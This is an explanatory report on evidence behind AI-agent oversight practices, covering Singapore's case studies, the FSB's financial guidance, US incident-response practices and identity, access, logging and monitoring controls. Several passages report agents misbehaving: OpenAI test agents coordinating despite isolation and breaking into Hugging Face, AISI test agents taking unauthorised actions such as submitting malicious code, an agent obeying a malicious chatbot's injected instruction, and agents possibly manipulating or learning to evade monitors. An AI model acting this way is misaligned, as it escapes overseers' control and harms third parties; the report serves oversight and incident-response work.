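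GovTech replaced some human approval with containment after trying both. This is useful evidence about the ordering agent in the restaurant kitchen, whose manager might also tire of approving every purchase. But it is one agency's judgement, and GovTech doesn't report how many approval requests it had before and after the change. IMDA recommends isolated environments to limit damage, but its advice on human oversight doesn't mention that they can also reduce the number of approvals.

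Agreement between case studies adds a little more evidence. Dayos, Tencent and the pharmaceutical company MSD all give agents more freedom for low-risk work and less for high-risk work. MSD uses five levels of agency, gives low-level agents a quick review, and is building automatic enforcement of its rules before it allows the highest levels. The same idea seems workable in quite different businesses. However, all three companies may have taken it from the same consultants and guides, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

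### Why they cannot show that a practice reduces harm

None of the fifteen case studies includes an error rate or a count of incidents. The only measured results are savings of time and money. These show that Dayos's help desk is cheaper, but not whether it is safer than the one it replaced, or safer than it would have been with two tiers or none.

Even a case study of a company with a good safety record would prove little without a comparison. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies sort their agents' actions into tiers, and 20 of them have a serious accident within a year. Another 100 companies use no tiers, and 20 of them also have a serious accident in that year. The tiers made no difference. But if ten of the 80 accident-free companies that used tiers write case studies, their readers will see only companies that used tiers and had no accidents.

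IMDA makes this problem worse by asking contributors for "practical examples of responsible deployment" that others can refer to. Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the first request in similar terms, as seeking case studies "demonstrating good practices". A company whose agent deleted a customer database would be unlikely to think the request was meant for it.

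Contributors also describe their own work, and several of them (Dayos, Cyber Sierra, Terminal 3, Workday and the recruitment company X0PA) sell products based on the kind of technology they describe. This affects the claims they make, although it doesn't make their accounts false, and a company that sells a control often understands it best. For example, Terminal 3 states that its design eliminates the risk of the agent leaking sensitive data. The reasoning is sound for the agent itself, which can't reveal data it never receives, but the case study mentions no outside test of whether the surrounding hardware and software work as intended.

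Later readers can easily overlook these limits. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* recommends that businesses use the case studies as benchmarks, and calls them "successful real-world implementations". As evidence of success, the case studies show only that the organisations ran these systems and were willing to write about them. The law firm discloses that one of its partners contributed to version 1.5.

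The case studies do include some failures. Cyber Sierra and GovTech both describe things that went wrong, but they had already found solutions, and solved problems are much easier to publish. Readers learn less about unsolved problems or about agents that companies quietly switched off.

### When someone else does the testing

In the most candid case study, Google, GovTech, IMDA and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency tested computer-use agents on possible government tasks to find faults. These agents operate a screen and keyboard much as a person would.

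One job was to help citizens apply for social assistance. The testers gave the agent some personal details that the application didn't need, to see if it would leave them out. It included them in a "significant number of cases". The testers logged its reasoning at each step and found that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. In another test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit an arbitrary web address, and in some instances it did. IMDA's summary gives no rates for either failure, but other organisations can use it to decide what to test for.

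City Developments Limited, a property company, let the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether its internal agent leaked information. The agent answers employees' questions from company data and is supposed to show them only what their role allows. Knovel logged in through seven accounts and tried to obtain information from areas that each account could not access. For example, a tester with a property account might ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that an authorised account received to see whether the agent had leaked anything. This small experiment had a proper comparison and provided far better evidence about one control than a description of the control would have.

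Knovel did this work in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which grew out of Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Testers could seldom rely on ready-made test data and had to create their own to suit the application. Seventeen case studies are too few to show how common a fault is, and they probably underrepresent careless organisations, because the participants had volunteered to be tested.

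### The Financial Stability Board revises its advice

Financial regulators have gone through a similar process, with more at stake for the companies involved. In June 2026, CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reported on a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In the survey, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they used AI agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots.

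The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, but its decisions are not binding. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published as a draft on 10 June, sets out twelve practices for financial institutions. They cover topics such as the board's duties, human oversight and the management of outside suppliers. The FSB calls them a "menu" and says it does not intend them as an international standard. It expects a small firm with low-risk uses to apply only the relevant practices, or to adapt them.

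Some of the practices come with case studies from real financial institutions, which the FSB included to show how a firm might apply its advice. In its consultation, the FSB asked whether these showed clearly enough how institutions can benefit from responsible adoption, whether they offered insights that a firm could act on, and whether anyone had more to contribute, particularly from outside banking. None of its seven questions asked for examples of failure. The consultation closed on 22 July. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists several responses from banking and insurance associations, and others from groups such as the AI Standards Lab.

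The FSB published the final text on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers closer human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. For example, a bank might let an agent refund small sums by itself but require a person's approval above a fixed amount or for any refund to a new account. The draft had already asked for approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, so the final text makes existing advice firmer and more general.

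The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". In June it had said that firms could consider adapting their human-resources controls to agents. This has some appeal because banks already know how to give a new employee a supervisor, limited permissions and a probation period. But many controls on employees work because people share a rough understanding of what their employer wants and fear losing their jobs, and firms can't assume either is true of an agent. In the final text, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

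The final advice improves on the draft, and the consultation seems to have helped. The FSB cited feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions and the distinct risks of the technology as reasons for strengthening its advice on agents. Policymakers had also become more worried after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July. These are good reasons to revise the advice, but they are not evidence that approval triggers prevent losses. The final version is still the considered opinion of regulators and the firms they consulted.

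### Should examples become rules?

The GFMA (2026), a trade body for banks and other firms in the capital markets, welcomed the FSB's work but objected to turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. A case study records what suited one institution, with its own customers and computer systems. If a supervisor treats it as a minimum, every other institution has to copy it or explain why it hasn't. Institutions might also become less willing to share examples if they expect them to become obligations, and honest case studies are already scarce.

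The worry is realistic even though the FSB's advice is voluntary. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises financial institutions to consider comparing their own arrangements with them. Voluntary advice can gain authority in this way, as TeleTrusT's guide to IT security did.

The FSB states in the text that its approach is not prescriptive, and tells firms to apply the practices in proportion to their size and risks. Banks may still worry that supervisors will treat the list as a set of requirements. The flexibility also creates the opposite problem, because firms can leave out whichever practices are expensive.

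A supervisor can avoid most of both problems by requiring the function and leaving the details to the firm. For example, it could require every bank to set approval triggers, give reasons for them and check that they work, without making all banks use the amount that one bank chose. The FSB's final wording is close to this. The weak evidence is another reason for this approach, since no case study can show that a particular threshold is the right one. But the evidence doesn't support leaving firms alone either, because a handful of success stories is too little to show that voluntary practice is good enough.

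### What a useful case study should record

IMDA's case studies could be better without being much longer. The Dayos example already describes the system and its controls well, and most of what is missing is numbers that the company could collect from its own records.

| What to record | What Dayos reports | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The situation before | It replaced its own ticketing software | Mistakes and security incidents under the old system |
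| Amount of use | Share of requests in each tier | Number of requests and months of operation |
| Mistakes and near misses (events that could readily have caused harm but did not) | None reported | How many there were, and how long each went unnoticed |
| Whether the controls work | Biweekly audits and engineers' approval | How often audits found errors and engineers refused a fix |
| Cost | $121,000 a year saved on licences | Staff time spent on audits and approvals |
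| Changes of plan | None reported | Safeguards that the company tried and abandoned |
| Who checked the account | No outside check reported | An independent reviewer, and a statement of what the company sells |

The figures from before the change matter most. Without them, even a complete list of the agent's mistakes wouldn't show whether the help desk had become safer, because human engineers also reset passwords for impostors. A company that introduces an agent in stages, as GovTech did, can also compare the teams that already use the agent with those still waiting for it, provided it doesn't give the agent to its most careful teams first.

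IMDA could request most of this by changing its invitation, which now asks contributors to demonstrate one part of the framework. It could also invite organisations that gave up on an agent to explain why anonymously, since few companies will put their name to an account of a failure. Other organisations would learn more from these accounts than from another successful launch.

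## How do failures turn into written practice?

Companies rarely volunteer an account of a failure, but some failures become public anyway. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. In October, three US agencies published ten practices for handling incidents of this kind. The guidance was probably partly a result of the attack, but the US government had already been planning guidance on AI incidents for a year before the attack.

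### The attack and the reports on it

According to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in Fortune, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and coordinate.

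OpenAI then invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own report. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the terms, which OpenAI set. The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in total, and could examine only the week of the attack. The agents' unauthorised activity lasted about two months and also compromised OpenAI's own computers. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, thinks this part was probably more important. OpenAI's report covers the whole period, but in less depth.

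The best public evidence about the attack therefore comes from a company that decided how much outsiders could see, and from investigators who acknowledge in a footnote that their work depends on good relations with such companies. This evidence is still far better than a case study a company writes about itself, because outsiders read the original logs. The time limit was a weakness, though. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, said the team's view changed in big ways over the six days, and that it learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves.

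### What the ten practices cover

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) appeared on 16 October, 95 days after the attack ended and 51 days after the two reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and guidance, the National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that also protects government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian networks. The full title uses "super intelligence" (SI), the term US agencies must use for AI under a recent executive order.

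The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and arranged them in five stages:

- **Prepare.** The developer gives each agent only the access it needs, limits communication between agents to intended channels, and builds a way to stop them quickly. It also runs drills and brings in outside auditors. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that a training run should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, which is close to what OpenAI now does with its safety cases.
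- **Detect.** The developer monitors the agents' reasoning and outputs as well as the computers and network they use. It can also plant "canaries", which reveal that an agent has gained access to something outside its limits.
- **Respond.** The developer shuts down the affected agents, pauses similar ones, and preserves the evidence, including the model's weights and records of its reasoning.
- **Recover.** Before restarting, the developer checks that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded events.
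- **Report.** The developer informs affected parties and the government, and shares information with the public where appropriate.

Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity. The agencies build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its incident response guide, SP 800-61, which NIST (2025) last revised in April 2025. The first of the ten practices, on technical controls, has ten steps. Eight carry a code that refers to the Cybersecurity Framework, and another cites SP 800-61. The only step without a reference, and one that conventional programs don't need, is to give agents instructions that state the scope and limits of their task.

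Borrowing this much helps because security teams already know how to do most of it. But these methods have a track record against human intruders, and nobody has yet shown that they work as well against agents. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, considers frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for systems whose reasons for their decisions can't be observed.

The newer advice addresses problems specific to investigating a model. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, so an agent could write something that manipulates its monitor. As the National Law Review explains, the agencies advise developers to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. They also advise having people verify key facts after an incident and using models from a different family to cross-check them. METR's team had run into this problem in August, when it used AI tools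 similar to the models it was investigating. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the tools "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

Another new idea is "training-safe recovery". The agencies advise developers to respond to bad behaviour in a way that doesn't reinforce it or make it harder to detect next time. If a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it breaking a rule during training, the model might learn to follow the rule, or it might learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies are right to raise the problem, but no one has an established method for solving it.

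The agencies leave two topics to future work: a severity score for incidents, and the use of AI to test a developer's own controls by attacking them where a mistake could harm critical systems. For now they advise against such tests. This is prudent, but developers who follow the advice can't use what may be their most capable testers where a failure would be worst.

### What counts as a control incident

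The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of ensuring human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. The limits may be implicit, so if the restaurant's ordering agent moved money out of the payroll account to get a bulk discount on flour, that would probably count as an incident even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

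An incident is a control incident if an AI system causes it, and a cybersecurity incident if it targets a computer system or its data. The attack on Hugging Face was both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission might cause a control incident without breaching any computer.

A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the ordering agent attempted the payroll transfer and the bank's software blocked it, that would probably be a near-miss.

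An event can be a control incident without doing any harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and the person who maintained the project refused it. The institute found no resulting harm. Many people would call this a near miss, but under the US definition it was probably an incident, because the agent had already gone beyond its task. (The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products.)

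The definition fills a gap. At a 2026 conference, the Gartner analyst Craig Porter had named the lack of a shared definition of an AI incident as one of three key issues, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. But without severity scores, "significant" remains vague, so two companies could follow the same text in good faith and report very different numbers of incidents.

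### Did the attack cause the guidance?

NIST traces the origins of the practices to well before the attack. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presents them as progress on a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which asked it to include AI in existing incident-response doctrine. NIST also mentions its May 2026 workshop, feedback from a task group of its AI consortium, and its experience of testing models. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported in May that NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI, had completed more than 40 evaluations.

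The problem was also already known. Somani, Friedman and colleagues had called for emergency planning a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). Brennen (2026) presented an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 at the May workshop, and 95% of them involved no attacker. By then METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

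Around 1 May, government agencies from five countries released a document on deploying AI agents safely, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). The National Law Review is therefore wrong to call the October practices the first government effort to help with the risks of agents.

NIST's plans from before the attack are the best test of what changed. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the workshop on 14 May, lists two workstreams, one to update the guidance on cyberattacks against AI systems and the other to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction. Neither was specifically about agents in training or evaluation, although NIST also used the slides to ask whether other guidance was needed. Months later, both were unfinished, and the document that was not on the May list had come out first. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines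 AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST still plans to update SP 800-61, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines.

This suggests that the attack, along with similar incidents at other companies that summer, changed both the timing and the subject. A short list of practices is easier to write than a new edition of a major guide, so NIST might have published something short first anyway. But ease of writing wouldn't explain why it chose training and evaluation, the setting in which OpenAI's agents had escaped.

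Whether the attack also shaped individual recommendations is harder to tell, because the evidence is mostly resemblance.

| Recommendation | Usual in cybersecurity? | Parallel in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents only the access they need | Yes | Would apply to almost any break-in |
| Limit communication between agents | Partly, since companies already divide up their networks | Agents meant to be isolated coordinated with one another |
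| Cross-check findings with models from another family | No | The investigators' AI tools believed the agents' reasoning |
| Notify third parties that were not the final target | Partly | Agents went through several systems before reaching Hugging Face |
| Report why the agent acted, as well as what it compromised | No | METR called for investigations into the causes of agents' behaviour |

The close parallels in the last four rows suggest that the attack probably influenced some of the details, though the same lessons could have come from other incidents. The practices are also milder than what METR asked for shortly after OpenAI's disclosure. METR wanted independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. The agencies recommend outside auditors but leave the terms to the company, so the most demanding part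 of the idea was lost, as tended to happen with the frontier safety frameworks.

### Laboratories and their victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism, arguing that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and neglected the organisations whose systems an agent might break into. Parnes co-founded the security firm Mitiga and is its chief operating officer, and so has a commercial interest in such organisations seeking more protection.

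The agencies do advise developers to set up a channel for reports from affected third parties, to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the damage. But a developer can notify a victim only if it knows what its agents have done. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. A victim in Hugging Face's position needs to know how to recognise an agent, what evidence to keep and whom to call, and the ten practices mostly don't address this.

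The agencies were open about their narrow audience, so Parnes's complaint is about guidance that doesn't exist yet. The planned update of SP 800-61 could provide it. Participants in the May workshop also wanted contracts to spell out vendors' duties and when they must report an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms would help a developer's customers, but not a victim that has no contract with the developer.

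Parnes also objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Suppose the restaurant's agent orders 400 kilograms of butter. It may have followed hidden text on a supplier's website, or it may have decided by itself that a huge order was the best way to avoid running out. The manager gets the same invoice in both cases, but only the second can be a control incident, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions.

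The distinction is useful because developers can address hidden text by securing what the agent reads and limiting what it can do as a result, whereas an agent that made the decision unprompted may have a fault in its training. Prompt injection can already count as a cybersecurity incident, and controls such as limited access reduce the damage in both cases. The distinction is harder to apply in the first hours, when nobody knows the cause. It also gives developers a reason to blame an outsider, since an attack is less embarrassing than a model that misbehaves unprompted. It would be better to report incidents before classifying them.

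Parnes's third complaint, that the practices say too little about agents' identities, concerns a subject that NIST is handling in separate work.

A more basic weakness of voluntary guidance is that companies can ignore it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wants Congress to make reporting of incidents and containment failures mandatory, and The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. The practices may gain force even without a new law. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. There is precedent for guidance gaining force, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US procurement rules require contractors to implement SP 800-53, another NIST publication.

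### What aviation has that AI lacks

Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, and there are usually more of them than accidents. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily report near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The best-known model for this is in aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1976. A pilot who drifts from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. The FAA generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

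Pilots therefore gain something by reporting. AI developers currently gain much less, because voluntary guidance can't protect a company from a lawsuit or a regulator. A National Law Review article advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, so they can keep the findings out of court. This is sensible for each company, but it discourages the sharing the agencies want.

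Incident reports are also harder to keep anonymous in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. Only a small number of companies train frontier models, and anyone in the field might recognise which one had the incident from a few technical details. Removing those details would protect the company but make the report less useful.

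A pilot usually notices a near miss, but an AI agent's near miss may go unnoticed among millions of log entries. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce it, because the same system can behave differently under similar conditions.

AI is closer to having a suitable body to receive the reports. NASA doesn't regulate the pilots who report to it, and NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so NIST's CAISI could play a similar role. The NSA is a less natural choice because companies with foreign customers might hesitate to send details of their weaknesses to an intelligence agency. Of the missing conditions, legal protection would be the easiest to supply, because Congress could grant it to companies that report promptly. A common format would also help. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it and the resulting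 effects.

Aviation also has the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently, alongside confidential reporting. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* presents the findings of a 2021 workshop on creating a similar body for cybersecurity. The United States has no such body for AI, which is why METR's researchers needed an invitation from OpenAI.

Few countries are much further ahead. In its November 2026 assessment, the World Internet Conference judged that only 6 of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seven had them for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. These figures predate the US practices, and because the first combines incident reporting with near-miss sharing, some of the six may only report incidents. By contrast, 16 of the 24 had stable arrangements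 for setting and updating standards, which reported failures ought to inform.

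## Which practices for overseeing agents are settled, and which are not?

Most advice on overseeing AI agents comes down to six practices. An organisation gives each agent its own identity, limits its access, logs what it does, monitors it while it works, keeps a way to stop it, and has a person approve its consequential actions. None is fully settled, but limited access and logging come closest because security teams already used them for people and ordinary software.

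### OpenAI's questions from 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed seven practices in December 2023, before most agents were built. Five of them largely overlap with the six above. The other two were to test whether an agent suits its task and to give it cautious default behaviour.

The paper also left some questions open, such as how to verify an agent's identity and which actions should need approval. A company can now give its own agents verifiable identities with existing technology, but an online shop may still struggle to tell a customer from the customer's agent. Regulators and companies increasingly agree that the need for approval should depend on risk, but they haven't agreed how risky an action must be to require it. The paper also recommended that users be able to shut down an agent at any time, but it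 is still unclear how reliably anyone could do this once the agent had started copies of itself elsewhere.

### What organisations report about their own agents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects public reports on how organisations manage AI risks. It set up this voluntary scheme at the G7's request as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency.

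The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, from December 2026, covers 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they include agents in risk management throughout a system's life. Only eight say they assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other software.

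The last figure is the most worrying, because an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can reach. The model behind the restaurant's ordering agent can do little damage if it only reads price lists, but it could empty the payroll account if someone connected it to the bank. Assessing the model alone wouldn't reveal that difference. A fuller assessment doesn't seem to need a large budget, since one very small firm checks what each of its AI tools can reach and what it could do without a person.

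All these figures come from the organisations themselves. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions combine tick-boxes with written descriptions, so the counts don't measure how well organisations carry out the practices they report. Some of the other 18 may assess the whole system without having mentioned it.

The sample is small and probably more careful than average. By May 2026, more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), and the OECD had 31 reports by September. Others may still file, since there is no final deadline. But if most of the volunteers don't describe a whole-system assessment, the practice is unlikely to be common among companies that didn't volunteer.

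### Agent identity

An agent with its own identity has a name that other systems recognise, a way to prove that the name is its own, and a recorded link to the person or company it works for. If the restaurant manager gives the ordering agent the manager's own password for a supplier's website, the supplier's records will show that the manager placed every order, and the manager can lock the agent out only by changing the password. If the agent has its own account, its orders appear separately, and the manager can cancel its access without losing their own.

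People still commonly give agents access to data and services by sharing their passwords, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026. Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that let one program use another. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who steals it can use it. Developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

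Better methods already exist. OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether one app may read your calendar in another, gives the app a token with limited rights instead of your password. The token can expire after a short time. SPIFFE, another framework, issues cryptographic identities to programs running on a company's own systems. NIST reports that many vendors are now building registries and permission systems for agents on top of such standards.

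NIST is trying to turn these methods into common practice. On 17 February 2026, its AI centre launched an initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also lists faster adoption and US dominance in the technology as aims. Better security can encourage adoption, since companies will hesitate to use agents they can't control, but it could also slow adoption if it makes agents slower or harder to install.

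The identity project had begun earlier that month. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last for one task or permanently, and how an agent could prove that it was authorised to take a particular action. They proposed to apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, using commercially available products in NIST's laboratories. They proposed to start with agents inside organisations, where a company has more control over the agent and the systems it uses.

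NIST received more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its work on digital identity, said in a talk that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, with more in favour of adapting them. He also said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts this kind of project (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

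*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya, Dissanayaka and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended adapting existing identity standards and having agents follow strict versions of them. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written for a separate NIST inquiry into agent security, describes the identity layer as "still maturing". The foundation maintains some of the standards in question, so it had little reason to exaggerate their gaps.

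The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, tried to extend its catalogue of identity risks from people to agents and found that agents needed a separate catalogue. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists several reasons. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, anyone may be able to copy it, and its abilities can grow while its permissions stay the same. Adapting existing standards is probably still the right choice within a company, where the harder task is getting people to use them. Kantara's objections apply more strongly on the open internet, where no single organisation issues the identities.

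NIST has so far offered ten tenets, which Booth et al. (2026) set out on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes rise. The system should separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

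NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, so a company can't satisfy the whole list just by buying products. NIST plans to test designs for businesses and consumers, then publish a practice guide with working examples. It is also taking comments on a rolling basis, according to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

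The evidence for separate identities comes mainly from earlier failures. Static and long-lived credentials have caused many serious security incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found working credentials and shared them with one another, and they would have found fewer if the credentials had been short-lived. A separate identity makes it easier to find out which agent did something harmful and to withdraw its access, but it doesn't stop an agent from doing harm within its permissions.

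### Least-privilege access

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and only until the task ends. The restaurant's agent might be able to read three suppliers' price lists and place orders up to a fixed sum, but have no access to payroll or the manager's email. Six national cyber agencies recommended this in joint guidance in May 2026. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes their advice to limit access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

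Security professionals have accepted this principle for decades, and NIST's SP 800-53 includes it as a control. Companies still find it hard to apply, even to their own staff, because people gain permissions as they change roles and seldom lose them. Zuplo cites a figure from the software company Kiteworks that 63% of organisations couldn't enforce limits on what agents use their access for. Both companies sell products that control access, so the figure may be too high.

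Agents also create a new difficulty. A payroll clerk's tasks are mostly known in advance, but an agent with a broad instruction may try several routes to its goal, so its owner can't predict which tools it will need. Booth and colleagues asked how to set minimal access for such an agent, and what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources. For example, a user may be allowed to see the staff rota and the list of sick days separately, but an agent that combined them might reveal who has a chronic illness.

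One approach is to grant an agent access step by step. The agent starts with very little access and requests specific permissions as it needs them, such as permission to read one file or pay one invoice. Software checks each request against fixed rules. NIST points to extensions of OAuth that can carry such detailed requests, and to work on narrowing permissions as one agent passes tasks to another.

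In the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs without escaping from their sandbox (Bhushan, 2026, *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*). They had more access than their task called for. If the sandbox had blocked posting to outside websites, the agents couldn't have sent malicious code to a public project that way, whatever they had decided to do.

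Of the six practices, least privilege has the best evidence for preventing harm, mostly because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or a person's attention. But it only works if the agent can't get around the restrictions. The US guidance on agent incidents tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes, and OpenAI's agents did get around controls that should have isolated them.

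### Activity logs

A log records what an agent did, when, with which data and on whose behalf. It should be hard to alter. Parnes argues for keeping it outside the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit its own log could remove the evidence of a mistake.

Logging is routine in company IT, but ordinary logs may not be enough for overseeing agents. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that if an agent uses an employee's account, a log will show that the account opened a file but may not show whether the employee or the agent opened it.

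There is strong evidence that logs help people investigate incidents. METR's researchers could reconstruct how hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept the records. There is much less evidence that logs prevent incidents. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* warns against mistaking a large volume of logs for oversight. A company that collects millions of entries without reading them will mostly learn about a problem after it has done damage.

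Booth and colleagues also asked how agents could log their intent, which would help distinguish a file deletion done as routine clean-up from one meant to hide something. But the agent itself would usually supply the explanation, and METR's own AI tools accepted such explanations too readily. The surrounding software's records of the agent's actions deserve more trust.

Logging has relatively strong formal backing. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and auditors who check a company against ISO/IEC 42001 may ask for evidence of what its agents did. Neither text specifies a common format for agents' logs.

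### Live monitoring

Live monitoring software watches an agent while it works and raises an alarm or blocks an action when something looks wrong. The monitor may follow fixed rules, such as a ban on contacting unknown websites, or it may be another AI model that reads the agent's reasoning and outputs. It can also look for patterns, since an agent can drift from its purpose through a series of steps that each seem harmless.

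The six agencies' guidance recommends continuous monitoring, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The US practices on incidents also include it for training and evaluation. It is unclear how many ordinary companies do it. Buying a dashboard is easy, but someone has to decide what counts as suspicious and respond to the alarms.

OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation for two months, which shows that monitoring at a leading developer can miss something serious, though better monitoring might have caught it. To judge a monitor, an organisation needs to know how many harmful actions the monitor misses and how often it raises false alarms.

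Another problem is that an agent could take hundreds of further steps in the ten minutes a person may need to read an alert. FedScoop therefore recommends linking monitoring to automatic enforcement, so that the system refuses requests outside the agent's role and withdraws the agent's privileges if its behaviour changes. False alarms then do more harm, because each one interrupts legitimate work.

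### The ability to stop an agent

An operator can stop an agent by shutting down its program, cutting its network connection or cancelling its credentials. A narrower option also helps. The restaurant manager might want to freeze the agent's payments while letting it finish comparing prices, particularly if a sudden shutdown would leave half the week's ingredients unordered.

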